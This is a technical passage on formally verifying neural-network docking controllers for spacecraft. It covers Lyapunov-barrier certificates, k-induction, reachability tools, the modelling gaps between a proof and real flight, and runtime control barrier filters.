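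Set propagation can sometimes prove safety without a time limit. If the enclosure at one step lies inside the enclosure at an earlier step, every later state also lies in a set that the tool has already checked, so the proof holds indefinitely. This suits a system that settles around a fixed point. A deputy on its way to the chief keeps moving into new positions, so its enclosures are unlikely to fall inside earlier ones until it arrives.

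### Certificates

A *certificate* is a function V that assigns a number to every state and has properties that imply safety or docking. A tool checks how a single step changes V instead of computing where the deputy will be after many steps.

The certificate V has to depend on velocity as well as position. Distance to the chief would be enough if the deputy came closer every second, but a deputy that starts out moving away needs several seconds to turn round, and its distance grows in the meantime.

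The docking task has an initial set, a set of goal states around the chief and a set of unsafe states. The deputy has to reach the goal without ever entering an unsafe state, which researchers call a *reach-while-avoid* task. V is a certificate for it if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that:

1. V(s) ≤ β for every initial state s.
2. V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s.
3. If V(s) ≤ β and s is not a goal state, then the next state s′ satisfies V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε.

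V must also have a lower bound γ.

The proof that this is enough takes only a few lines. By the first condition, V is at most β at the start. The third condition then applies at every step until the deputy reaches the goal, so after k steps

$$V(s_k) \le \beta - k\varepsilon$$

V therefore never rises to α, and by the second condition the deputy never enters an unsafe state. It must also arrive, because V cannot fall below γ. The number of steps before it reaches the goal is at most

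$$\frac{\beta-\gamma}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof no longer needs a time limit because the third condition does not depend on how long the deputy has been flying. But the condition must hold at every state where V is at most β, including states that no real flight would visit.

Engineers used certificates long before neural networks. Wang, Seiler and colleagues use a similar function to prove the gain bound for the linear controller with a neural correction. It is a quadratic function of the difference between two runs, and its value shrinks at every step when both runs have the same disturbances. An optimisation program finds its coefficients. No such simple formula is available for the speed limit with a neural policy, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as V.

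### The Stanford docking model

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* applies this method to planar docking. The team, led from Stanford University, uses the same equations, mass, speed limit and 1 N thrust limit as the ARCH-COMP benchmark, but a different part of the flight:

- The deputy starts at rest, anywhere in a square centred on the chief. The square extends a metres from the chief in each direction along both axes, and the team tried values of a from 1 to 11.
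- The goal is a square 0.7 m wide around the chief, which fits inside the original docking circle. The deputy must also obey the speed limit there, so it docks at no more than about 0.201 m/s.
- A state is unsafe if the deputy exceeds the speed limit or is more than a + 1 metres from the chief along either axis.

The outer boundary and the speed limit keep every state that the tool has to check within a bounded region, where a neural network's output always has a lowest value.

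The policy has two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two of 30. The policy has about 520 weights, making it 130 times smaller than the benchmark network. The policy and certificate both use ReLU units instead of tanh because the team's verifier needs networks made of linear pieces.

### Training against counterexamples

The team did not take a finished policy and look for a certificate to fit it. They trained the two networks together in a loop:

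1. Train a first policy with PPO, as in the original environment.
2. Train the policy and the certificate together on sampled states until neither condition 1 nor condition 3 fails on any sample.
3. Ask the verifier for a state, anywhere in the region, that breaks a condition.
4. If it finds one, add that state and others near it to the training data, and return to step 2.
5. If none exists, stop. The networks now have a proof.

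Adding the neighbouring states makes training less likely to fix one state while leaving the same problem in those around it. Mandal and colleagues also train the certificate alone for the first few rounds, because a certificate with random weights would push the policy in random directions.

The loss in step 2 penalises each condition by the amount by which a sample misses it:

$$\text{average of } \max(0,\ V(s)-\beta+\delta_1) \;+\; 10 \times \text{average of } \max(0,\ V(s')-V(s)+\varepsilon+\delta_2)$$

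The first average runs over initial states, and the second over states where V is at most β. Condition 3 has ten times the weight because it is much harder to satisfy. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ add a safety margin. In the proof, V only has to fall by 0.0000001 per step, but the training target is a thousand times larger, so a small error between samples need not break the condition.

For step 3 the team used Marabou, a verifier that is *complete* as well as sound. Given enough time, it returns either a proof or a real counterexample. It can do this because a ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero. Once Marabou fixes the side for every unit, only linear constraints remain, and a standard solver can decide whether any state satisfies them. This is difficult because the number of combinations of sides doubles with every unit.

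Checking condition 3 uses one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, one for the present state and one for the next. Together they have 160 hidden units, compared with 20,560 in CLIPPER's graph for 40 steps of the benchmark. Mandal and colleagues also divide the region into smaller boxes to shorten each check, much as other tools split an initial set.

### Filtering and chaining certificates

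Even with small networks, a plain certificate was very hard to train. The team tried five times for each starting square and stopped each attempt after 12 hours. They obtained only one verified certificate, for the smallest square.

Part of the difficulty is that V must be high on every unsafe state and low just inside the safe region, and a small network cannot easily form such a steep edge all the way round. The team's first improvement, *filtering*, uses a few lines of ordinary code to handle the unsafe and goal states. The code returns 1.2 for an unsafe state and −10 for a goal state, and calls the network only for the rest. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, condition 2 then holds automatically. Any step into the goal also lowers V sharply, so the network does not have to learn that drop.

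The verifier now checks every state that has V ≤ β and is neither unsafe nor in the goal. The next state must be safe, and it must either be in the goal or have a V at least ε lower.

Filtering was enough for squares extending 2 m from the chief, but became unreliable at 3 m and failed at 4 m. To cover larger squares, the team built chains of policies, each with its own certificate. The innermost policy takes the deputy from a small square to the chief. The next policy starts from a larger square and only has to bring the deputy to a state where the inner certificate is at most β. From there, the inner proof guarantees the rest of the flight.

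Suppose the inner policy has a proof for starts within 3 m and the outer policy has one for starts within 5 m. A deputy that starts 4 m away flies under the outer policy until the inner certificate's value falls to β, then switches to the inner policy. The inner proof applies even if the deputy is still moving when it switches, because the proof covers every state with a low enough value, not only starts at rest.

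The flight software therefore has to include the inner certificates as well as the policies, because it uses the certificates' values to decide when to switch. The certificates are small enough that including them adds little overhead. The flight computer can also use them to check quickly whether a proof covers the deputy's current state, which is less direct with an enclosure computed on the ground.

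### What the team proved

The table gives the number of successful attempts for each method. For the chains, it counts attempts at the last certificate, after the inner ones had succeeded.

| Starts within, on each axis | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
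| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | – | – | 5 of 5 |

The largest proof uses five policies, for squares extending 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 m from the chief. It shows that a deputy starting at rest anywhere in the outermost square eventually docks, never exceeds the speed limit on the way and never strays more than 12 m along either axis.

The fastest complete chain took 5.7 hours and the slowest 9.1 hours. These totals include only the fastest of the five attempts at each inner stage, and three of the five attempts at the innermost certificate, for the 3 m square, failed. An engineer who ran one attempt at a time could therefore wait much longer.

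The guarantee of arrival is also weak in practice. With ε = 0.0000001, the proof allows ten million steps for every unit between β and the lower bound, or about 116 days at one step per second. Actual flights are far shorter, since V usually falls faster than the proof requires. But the proof shows only that the deputy eventually docks, not that it docks before running out of fuel. An engineer who needs a deadline would have to verify a larger ε.

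### What the simulations showed

The same paper gives statistics for policies trained with PPO alone. The team simulated 4,000 flights for each network size, starting at rest within 10 m of the chief on each axis:

| Units in each hidden layer | Flights within the safety limit | Flights that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
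| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

These figures help to explain why the team retrained the policy during the search for a certificate, although they are not proof and none of the networks in the table is one of the verified policies. PPO produced policies of 16 and 32 units that nearly always docked but usually broke the speed limit on the way. No certificate could exist for such a policy. The verified policies have 20 units per layer, so networks of about this size can be safe with the right training.

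The policy with two layers of 64 units had a perfect record, but nobody has reported a proof for it.

### k-induction

Mandal and colleagues also tried to prove docking without training a certificate. They used *k-induction*, an extension of ordinary induction. An ordinary induction proof that a property always holds has two parts: the property holds at the start, and every state with the property leads to another state with it. The second part often fails because some states that the system can never reach have the property but lead to states without it. In k-induction, the property must hold for the first k steps, and any k consecutive states with the property must lead to another state with it.

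For example, suppose the deputy's thrusters respond late, so that its speed in two seconds' time is always nine tenths of its speed now:

$$v_{t+2} = 0.9\,v_t$$

The property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s. Ordinary induction fails because an earlier command has already fixed the speed one second from now, so knowing that the present speed is within the limit doesn't bound the next one. Proof by k-induction with k = 2 works because if two consecutive speeds are at most 0.2 m/s, the next is at most 0.18 m/s. So if the first two speeds are within the limit, all later speeds are too.

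Proving docking requires a quantity that keeps falling, but distance does not fall at every step. A deputy 10 m away and moving outward at 0.2 m/s has to brake first. At full thrust, it stops after 2.4 seconds and gets closer than 10 m only in the fifth second. Its speed, however, falls in the first second. Mandal and colleagues therefore looked for a number of steps, k, after which either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. They measured both as sums of absolute values, |x| + |y| and |ẋ| + |ẏ|, which Marabou can handle exactly.

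The original network, with 256 units per layer, failed this test. For many regions, Marabou found a counterexample for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started 0.74 m from the chief, almost at rest, and flew steadily away for many steps before turning back. The policy really did behave this way, so a loose enclosure was not the cause. Mandal and colleagues then trained a 20-unit policy with a reward that used the same measure of distance and rose steeply near the chief. The new policy flew almost straight to the target.

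For this policy, they proved the property for positions up to 25 m from the chief on each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s on each axis. They divided these states into 71 regions and needed values of k from 1 to 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each to prove. The slowest took 72 minutes, and all 71 together took almost four hours. Regions near the chief were the hardest.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove that the deputy docks. A deputy could satisfy the property forever while circling the chief every 24 seconds on an ellipse 1.5 m long and 1 m wide. Within six seconds of any point on this loop, the deputy is either closer to the chief or moving more slowly than it was at that point, but it never enters the goal. The thrusters are strong enough to keep it on this path, and its speed stays below 0.2 m/s.

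Mandal and colleagues left a further property for future work: a deputy that starts to approach always ends up closer by some fixed amount. Even this property, as they write it, would not be enough. A deputy on the ellipse can satisfy it at every sample, because neither property stops the deputy from moving away again afterwards. The proof also covers only states inside the chosen region and does not show that the deputy stays there. A certificate avoids both problems because its value can never rise again and its unsafe set includes everything outside the boundary.

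### Other attempts on the same task

Mandal and colleagues report several failed attempts. In one, they used polar coordinates, which make the property to prove very simple because distance is itself a state variable. They trained a policy with polar inputs, but the equations of motion became so nonlinear that their attempt to approximate them with linear pieces did not work.

They also divided the state space into a grid of cells and used Marabou to find which cells the deputy could reach from each one in a single step. If no path of cells formed a cycle or left the grid, every deputy would have to dock. But they found cycles however finely they divided the cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid. These paths don't necessarily correspond to real flights, because the grid doesn't record where in a cell a deputy arrives. If one deputy can go from cell A to cell B and another from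 B to cell C, the grid contains a path from A through B to C, even if no deputy can follow it. The worst cells were those with velocities near zero, where a small difference determines which way the deputy moves next.

Forward propagation failed because the researchers could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. They also tried working backward from the goal, looking for a set of states that certainly lead into it, then a set that leads into that one, but the sets they could compute were too small.

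Rober, Everett and How (2022) explain in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* that working backward from a target is difficult because most networks have no inverse, so a tool cannot run the policy in reverse. Instead, it has to bound the policy's output over all the states from which some permitted thrust could reach the target. If the target is an obstacle, the computed set can safely be too large, because it must contain every state that might lead there. But the set for a goal may contain only states that are certain to reach it, so looser bounds make the set smaller. They tested their method on a simple moving mass and a ground robot, not on docking.

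Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) gave up the proof to handle a much more realistic spacecraft. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, they trained a network to estimate the states from which a deputy can dock within ten seconds without a collision. Their full model has 13 state variables, including the deputy's orientation and rotation. With the network as its controller and a safety filter to override it near the chief, the deputy docked in 98.88% of 10,000 simulated flights but still collided in 0.58%.

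As with a certificate, a low value of the trained function is supposed to mean that the deputy can dock safely, but Thorup and colleagues checked this only on sampled states. In a planar version with six variables, they compared the function with a numerical solution on a grid. The network recognised 81% of the states from which docking was possible and wrongly accepted 0.15% of the others. Some of those errors may come from inaccuracies in the grid solution, but a sound method could not accept any unsafe state.

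### Certificates and reachability tools compared

The Stanford proofs establish much more than JuliaReach's result on the ARCH-COMP benchmark, but they apply to a controller that is easier to verify and to a different part of the approach.

| | Largest Stanford proof | JuliaReach's benchmark proof |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Speed limit, docking and an outer boundary | Speed limit |
| Duration | Until docking | 40 s |
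| Policy | Five networks with two layers of 20 ReLU units | One network with two layers of 256 tanh units |
| Starting positions | Within 11 m on each axis, on all sides of the chief | 70 to 106 m on both axes |
| Starting velocities | Zero | Up to 0.14 m/s on each axis |
| Motion between samples | Not covered | Covered |
| Policy changed to obtain the proof | Yes | No |

The farthest Stanford start is 15.6 m from the chief, while the nearest benchmark start is 99 m away. Neither result covers starts between these distances, so an engineer could not combine them into a proof of a whole approach even if the policies were the same.

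The starting sets are hard to compare by size. The Stanford square is 22 m wide and the benchmark's is 36 m, but the Stanford deputies all start at rest, so their initial set has no volume in the four dimensions of position and velocity. The zero volume understates the result, because the proof also covers every moving deputy whose certificate value is at most β. The team does not report how large that set is, but it must at least include all the states that the deputies pass through on their way in.

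The discrete-time model greatly simplifies the certificate method. Because the equations have an exact solution over each step, checking condition 3 involves one linear update and three small networks. However, such a certificate gives no guarantee between samples. Reachability tools such as CORA and JuliaReach enclose the motion between samples, but CLIPPER does not.

Network size is the more serious restriction. As a network grows, a reachability tool returns looser bounds, while a complete verifier may not finish at all. Nobody has reported a docking certificate for a network as wide as the benchmark's, and Mandal and colleagues chose 20 units partly because 256 made verification slow.

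A chain of policies could in principle extend the method to longer distances without larger networks. From 11 m, reaching the benchmark's outer edge at 106 m in steps of 2 m would take 48 more policies. If each took as long as the fastest run of the fifth stage, a little over two hours, the extension would take about 100 hours. That is feasible, but later stages could take longer because they have to cover ever larger regions, and the fifth stage was already the slowest. In 2024, Mandal and colleagues described scaling to larger distances as ongoing work.

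A reachability tool can examine a policy that an engineer has already chosen. The Stanford loop changes the policy until a proof exists, so it suits a project that can still redesign its controller. An engineer could freeze the policy and train only the certificate, but then could not fix the policy if it were unsafe.

### Successors

Recent work addresses some of these restrictions, but has not yet produced a larger docking proof. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) avoid alternating between training and checking. Their loss function uses sound bounds over whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero is itself a proof. Their method also handles continuous time and produces *barrier certificates*, which separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones. These prove safety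 but not arrival, so a docking proof would still need a function that decreases over time. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends proofs of both safety and arrival to several systems that affect one another.

The most direct successor, *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (2026), addresses inaccuracy in the model. Wang, Wu and Singh point out that existing certificates hold only for fixed, ideal dynamics, and they train ones that remain valid when the dynamics change within limits. For these certificates, V must fall for every state the deputy might be in after the next step, not just the one the model predicts.

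The Stanford certificates guarantee only that V falls by at least 0.0000001 per step, so even a tiny error in the predicted next state could make V rise instead. In an actual flight V will often fall by much more, but the proof does not guarantee it. To cover a deputy whose mass is uncertain by a few percent, the team would have to repeat the search with a stricter third condition, and it is not known how large a starting square they could then certify.

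## Checking what the proof covers in flight

A "verified" verdict applies to the closed loop modeled in the verification tool, so before flight a reviewer has to check that the spacecraft has the same closed loop. The Stanford certificates could fail after a tiny error in the predicted next state. Proofs by reachable sets also have weak points in how the model treats time, in the software, and in the physics that the benchmark leaves out.

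### Time steps

Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps can reverse a verification result. In TORA, another benchmark in the competition, a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. Two of the benchmark's networks have to bring the cart into a goal region within five seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that all four tools verified both networks in continuous time. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps of 0.5 s, simulated runs of both networks missed the goal. The two groups describe the output scaling of one network differently, so the comparison is more reliable for the other, which has a tanh output.

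The Euler steps alone are enough to explain the failure. Let p be the cart's position and q its velocity. Without the weight, the spring keeps p² + q² constant, but an Euler step gives

$$p' = p + \tfrac12 q, \qquad q' = q - \tfrac12 p, \qquad p'^2 + q'^2 = 1.25\,(p^2+q^2)$$

The size of the oscillation, √(p² + q²), therefore grows by 12% per step and triples in ten steps. It starts at about 0.88 and is at most 0.92 anywhere in the goal region. The weight can change q by at most 0.05 per step, which is too little to cancel the growth, so no network could reach the goal in this model. In the exact motion, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set ends up almost at the edge of the goal without any help from the weight.

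Docking is less sensitive to Euler steps because the orbital terms are weak. But the exact matrices take no more computation to use, so a reviewer should ask for them, along with a bound on the motion between samples.

### Held commands

The flight computer holds each thrust for a second, and the model has to do the same because timing can change the result of a proof. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, a controller has to bring an inverted pendulum to within 1 radian of upright in half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools verified this with commands held for 0.05 s. Immrax, which assumes that the network acts continuously, found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. The controller also fails when the motion is computed with Euler steps.

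| Benchmark | Continuous motion, held commands | Continuous motion and commands | Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, tanh network | Verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | Verified by immrax | Fails |
| Single pendulum | Verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | Falsified by immrax | Fails |

These verdicts don't contradict each other, because each column describes a different closed loop.

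In the pendulum's case, assuming continuous commands made a good controller look bad. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a deputy brakes with a thrust of −30v newtons, up to the 1 N limit. If the thrust responds continuously, the speed falls by 92% every second. If the computer holds the thrust for a second, a small speed v becomes

$$v' = v - \frac{30v}{12} = -1.5\,v$$

The deputy overshoots by more each time, until it reverses direction every second at 0.03 to 0.05 m/s under full thrust. A proof that assumed continuous commands would show that this deputy comes to rest.

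### Errors in the tool

A program that implements a sound algorithm can still contain mistakes. In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's enclosures for a quadrotor did not contain the simulated runs, so those enclosures proved nothing. On a second benchmark, both CORA's enclosures and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. Simulations don't use enclosures, so the cause there was more likely a difference in the equations, the network or the settings.

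Neither problem concerned docking, and both date from 2023. CORA has had later releases, including the 2026 version that Akinwande and colleagues used. A reviewer should therefore repeat the test on the exact version that produced the proof, by simulating many runs, including some from the corners of the initial set, and checking that every run stays inside the enclosures. A run that clearly leaves them shows that something is wrong. If all the runs stay inside, the enclosures could still be too small somewhere else, so a second proof from a tool that uses a different method is better evidence. JuliaReach's docking result has no such second proof yet.

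Converting the network from one file format to another can also introduce errors. To run immrax, Akinwande and colleagues wrote a converter and checked that its networks agreed with those from their own loader to within 0.0001. A thrust error of 0.0001 N throughout the 40-second docking run would change the velocity by about 0.0003 m/s. That is small compared with the 0.007 m/s margin at the tightest corner, but a strict proof has to include it. Agreement on sampled inputs also doesn't bound the difference on other inputs.

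Even the written record of a verdict can be wrong. In their table, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result on the Attitude Control benchmark as falsified, but in their text they write that immrax verified it. The log of the run should show which verdict is correct, so it belongs with the proof.

### The equations in the code

A tool proves a property of the equations that someone typed into it. Wang and colleagues' docking task shows how easily a mistake could enter. They treat the speed limit as a fifth state variable, v_safe, so they need an equation for its rate of change. They print

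$$\dot v_{\text{safe}} = \frac{2n\,(x\dot x + y\dot y)}{v_{\text{safe}}}$$

but differentiating the speed limit gives

$$\dot v_{\text{safe}} = \frac{2n\,(x\dot x + y\dot y)}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}$$

The printed formula divides by the speed limit instead of the distance. At the tightest starting point, (24, 24) m, the distance is 33.9 m and the limit is 0.27 m/s, so the printed rate is about 126 times too large. A coasting deputy that stays within the limit for the full two minutes would appear to exceed it after 1.3 seconds. The error would also change the thrust, because this network takes the speed limit as an input.

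The results suggest that this is only a misprint. Under the printed equation, the speed limit falls to zero once a deputy from that starting point has come 0.53 m closer to the chief. POLAR-Express verified the speed limit for all 120 steps, so if the printed equation were the one used, the deputy would hardly have approached in two minutes, which is unlikely for a network trained to dock.

RINO's run ended in a division by zero. The printed equation could cause this, but so could the correct one if the enclosure grew to include the chief's position.

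A reviewer of this proof would have to read the code for the docking benchmark to find out which equation the tools used. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) name a public repository that holds the benchmark files in a shorter paper, also called *POLAR-Express*. JuliaReach's docking script avoids the problem because its only variables are the four state variables and the two thrusts. It also calculates 3n² and 2n from n, which leaves fewer numbers to mistype.

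Descriptions of networks need the same care. Sasaki and colleagues' benchmark description lists both TORA reach networks with sigmoid hidden layers, but they call one the ReLU/tanh controller in their results. Checking the network file would show which is right.

### Physics outside the model

The benchmark models the deputy as a point with perfect sensors and thrusters. The table gives estimates of how much some of the effects it leaves out could change the deputy's velocity. For comparison, the smallest starting margin is 0.007 m/s. *Safe and Constrained Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (Petersen, Caverly and colleagues, 2024) is a tutorial on the wider problem of rendezvous and docking, including its constraints and its guidance, navigation and control.

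| Missing effect | Example | Possible effect on velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | Each velocity reading wrong by 0.005 m/s | 0.007 m/s error in speed |
| Thruster fault | One thruster stuck fully open | 0.083 m/s every second |
| Thrust quantisation | Pulses only in multiples of 0.1 s | Up to 0.004 m/s per axis every second |
| Delay | A full reversal of thrust arrives 1 s late | 0.17 m/s on that axis |
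| Attitude error | Deputy turned 5 degrees, one thruster at full power | 0.007 m/s sideways every second |
| Orbital eccentricity | Eccentricity of 0.01 | About 0.0005 m/s over 40 s |

A thruster fault is too large to treat as a disturbance in the proof. If the thruster that pushes along +x sticks open, the opposite thruster can cancel its thrust but cannot also slow the deputy. A proof for this case needs a separate model of the fault, and the analysis may show that no policy can keep the deputy within the limit.

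Quantisation matters because real thrusters often switch fully on or off. At the tightest corner, the deputy needs only about 0.01 N of braking, which a 1 N thruster could deliver as a 0.01 s pulse each second. If the shortest pulse is 0.1 s, the hardware may round this command to zero, and the deputy then coasts over the limit. *Development of Thrust Control System for Spacecraft's Docking Maneuver* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2024) calls precise thrust control essential for docking and proposes a design process for it.

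A delay can make a stable controller unstable. With a braking thrust of −18v, the speed changes sign and halves every second. If each command arrives a second late, the speed depends on the two previous values:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - 1.5\,v_{k-1}$$

The deputy now oscillates, and the oscillation grows by about 22% per second until the thrusters reach their limit. The model needs the previous thrust as two extra state variables to cover a one-step delay.

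Orbital eccentricity is the least urgent item to check for a proof that covers only 40 seconds. The orbital rate varies along an elliptical orbit, so the constant n in the equations is only an average. The resulting error grows with time and with eccentricity. Ankersen's doctoral thesis (2011) covers rendezvous and docking on elliptical orbits, including solutions for the relative motion.

A runtime filter relies on a model too, so these omissions can also affect its guarantee.

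### A velocity error of 5 millimetres per second

Suppose the navigation system reads each velocity component 0.005 m/s too low. The flight computer sees a deputy at (70, 70) m with 0.28 m/s on each axis, which is inside the initial set. The true velocity is 0.285 m/s on each axis, so the deputy starts outside the set that the proof covers. Its speed is

$$v = \sqrt2 \times 0.285 = 0.4031 \text{ m/s}$$

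and the limit is 0.4033 m/s. The margin has shrunk from 0.0074 to 0.0003 m/s. If the error is larger than about 0.0052 m/s per axis, the deputy can already be over the limit when its sensors show a legal start.

The reviewer could keep the true start inside the initial set by requiring measured velocities of at most 0.275 m/s, but this would not be enough, because the policy keeps using the wrong readings. In the linear braking example, the thrust becomes −2(v − 0.005), and the speed settles at 0.005 m/s while the sensor reads zero. If a policy keeps its measured speed just under the limit, its true speed could be 0.007 m/s over the limit for as long as the error lasts.

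The smallest starting margin is much larger on JuliaReach's smaller initial set, and the same error reduces it only from 0.205 to 0.198 m/s. The existing proof still doesn't cover the error, but a new proof that included it would be more likely to succeed on this set than on the full one.

### Adding disturbances to the proof

To cover such errors, an engineer adds them to the closed loop as unknown quantities with known bounds:

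$$s_{k+1} = A\,s_k + B\,\bigl(\pi(s_k + e_k) + f_k\bigr) + w_k$$

Here e_k is the measurement error, f_k is the error in the delivered thrust, and w_k covers other errors in the predicted motion. The proof must hold for every combination of these errors within their bounds. In each round, the tool bounds the network's output over all the states the sensors might report, then adds the possible thrust and motion errors to the next enclosure.

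In Akinwande and colleagues' general model, the disturbance enters the equation after the network, as f_k and w_k do. They set it to zero for docking. To include a sensor error, they would have to add it to the network's input as well.

A proof's coverage also depends on whether it allows errors to change during the flight. The competition's car benchmark has a small unknown disturbance, which JuliaReach models as a constant with an unknown value. That covers a fixed bias but not noise. Akinwande and colleagues let the disturbance take a new value at every step, which covers more cases. The extra cases matter because a push that changes direction in time with an oscillation can amplify it more than a constant push can. For docking, a constant velocity error adds two state variables that never change, while a varying error adds two unknowns per step, or 80 over the 40 steps.

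Eighty unknowns are few compared with the more than 20,000 error terms that the tanh units can add over the same period. The lost margin is a greater drawback, and how much is lost depends on the tool. In the braking example, a velocity error of up to 0.005 m/s adds at most 0.005 m/s to the speed if the tool tracks the dependency between speed and thrust. If the tool stores them as separate intervals, the error's contribution grows to 2.4 m/s in 40 seconds.

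Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system for cars, and the results show how hard uncertain sensing can be to handle. The car's motion follows two linear equations, even simpler than docking. A neural network that generates images replaces the camera, and four of its inputs are unknown and can change at every step. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752 undecided, more than a quarter of the grid. The image network is also much larger than a docking policy, so the unknown inputs are only part of the difficulty.

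Engineers can also include disturbances in training. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a controller together with a flat-sided region that the state never leaves under any disturbance within set bounds. Their test checks the signs of certain rates of change at a single point, so it needs no step-by-step enclosures and its guarantee has no time limit. The method assumes that the network adjusts its commands continuously, so extending the proof to a deputy that holds its thrust for a second would need a further argument.

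### Retraining

The proof does not cover a retrained network, even if the new policy is just as safe. Fine-tuning can change a policy almost everywhere, as it did in Kresse and colleagues' cruise controllers.

The reviewer should confirm that the verified file and the flown file are identical, for example by comparing checksums. Engineers often round a network's weights to fewer digits to make it run faster on a small processor. The rounded network is a different function and needs its own proof, even though nobody retrained it.

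If the original proof allows for thrust errors, an engineer can check some changes to the network without repeating it. A proof that covers errors of up to 0.01 N per axis also covers any new network whose thrust stays within 0.01 N per axis of the old network's at all states in the enclosures, provided that no other thrust error uses up the allowance. A tool can check this by comparing the two networks, without following the spacecraft through 40 steps. This check could work for rounded weights. Retraining is more likely to change the thrust by more than 0.01 N (1% of its maximum) somewhere, and the engineer then has to repeat the full proof. A policy that keeps learning in flight would need such a check after every update, before the new weights control the thrusters.

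## What a runtime filter guarantees on the same task

A runtime filter needs no new proof when the network's weights change, because the filter's guarantee does not depend on how the network computes its commands. The filter needs only the deputy's current state, the network's latest command and a model of the spacecraft.

### The smallest change to the command

Let h be the deputy's margin below the speed limit:

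$$h = 0.2 + 2n\,d - v$$

The deputy obeys the limit as long as h is not negative. A function like this is a *control barrier function* if the thrusters can always stop it from falling below zero. At each step, the filter takes the policy's command F_π and finds the closest thrust F that meets a condition on h:

$$\min_{|F_x|,\,|F_y|\,\le\, 1}\; \|F - F_\pi\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h + 0.1\,h \ge 0$$

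The condition lets the margin shrink by at most 10% of its current size per second. If it holds at every instant, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−0.1t), so a positive margin never reaches zero. The rate ḣ depends linearly on the thrust, so choosing the thrust is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The 0.1 is a design choice, and a larger value lets the policy fly closer to the limit before the filter acts.

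A switching filter instead predicts where the policy's command would take the deputy by the next step. If that state is unsafe, the filter replaces the whole command with one from a backup controller, such as full braking. This is simpler and faster, but the deputy may brake much harder than it needs to. Hobbs and colleagues combine the two methods to enforce 14 limits at once, using switching for limits that do not fit a barrier condition, such as total fuel use.

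### The filter at the tightest corner

Suppose the deputy is at (70, 70) m with a velocity of (−0.28, −0.28) m/s, heading straight for the chief. Its margin h is 0.00736 m/s. If F∥ is the thrust along the direction of travel, then

$$\dot h = -0.00081 + 0.00016 - \frac{F_\parallel}{12}$$

The first term is the fall in the speed limit as the deputy approaches. The second comes from the orbital term 3n²x, which slows a deputy moving inward from above. The Coriolis terms turn the velocity without changing the speed, so they drop out. Adding 0.1h = 0.00074 and requiring the total to be at least zero gives

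$$F_\parallel \le 0.00095 \text{ N}$$

The filter therefore allows only about a thousandth of a thruster's force in the direction of travel. It puts no limit on braking or on sideways thrust:

| Policy's command (N) | Filtered command (N) | Margin after one second |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), straight ahead | (−0.0007, −0.0007) | 0.007 m/s |
| (−1, 0), partly ahead | (−0.50, 0.50) | 0.002 m/s |
| (1, 1), full braking | Unchanged | 0.125 m/s |
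| (1, −1), sideways | Unchanged | −0.010 m/s |

### Covering the whole second

The sideways command passes the filter but still breaks the speed limit. At the sampling instant, the thrust is at right angles to the motion, so it does not change the speed. But the thrusters hold the command for one second, adding 0.12 m/s of sideways velocity. The deputy crosses the limit after 0.63 seconds and reaches 0.413 m/s by the end of the second.

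Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that meeting the barrier condition only at the samples is not enough for safety, and they prove several stricter conditions that are. With the signs used here, one of them is

$$\dot h + \frac{\gamma}{T}\,h \;\ge\; \frac{T\eta}{2}$$

where T is the time between samples, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and η bounds how quickly ḣ can fall during the step. At this corner η is about 0.05 m/s³. With T = 1 s and γ = 0.1, the left side is the same as before, but the right side rises from zero to 0.025. The filter then demands about 0.3 N of braking, although 0.01 N would keep a deputy on this course within the limit. The bound also grows as the deputy slows, because the same sideways push turns a slow velocity more sharply. Near rest it fails altogether, since speed has no derivative at zero.

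For docking, it is better to check the state at the end of the second. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) develops this idea for general systems, with a condition that compares h at successive samples and includes an allowance for the motion between them. A simple version for the docking task is

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge 0.0001 \text{ m/s}$$

Two facts prove that this filter is safe within 150 m of the chief:

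- If the margin is at least 0.0001 m/s at both ends of a second, it stays positive in between, because the motion between samples can reduce it by less than that.
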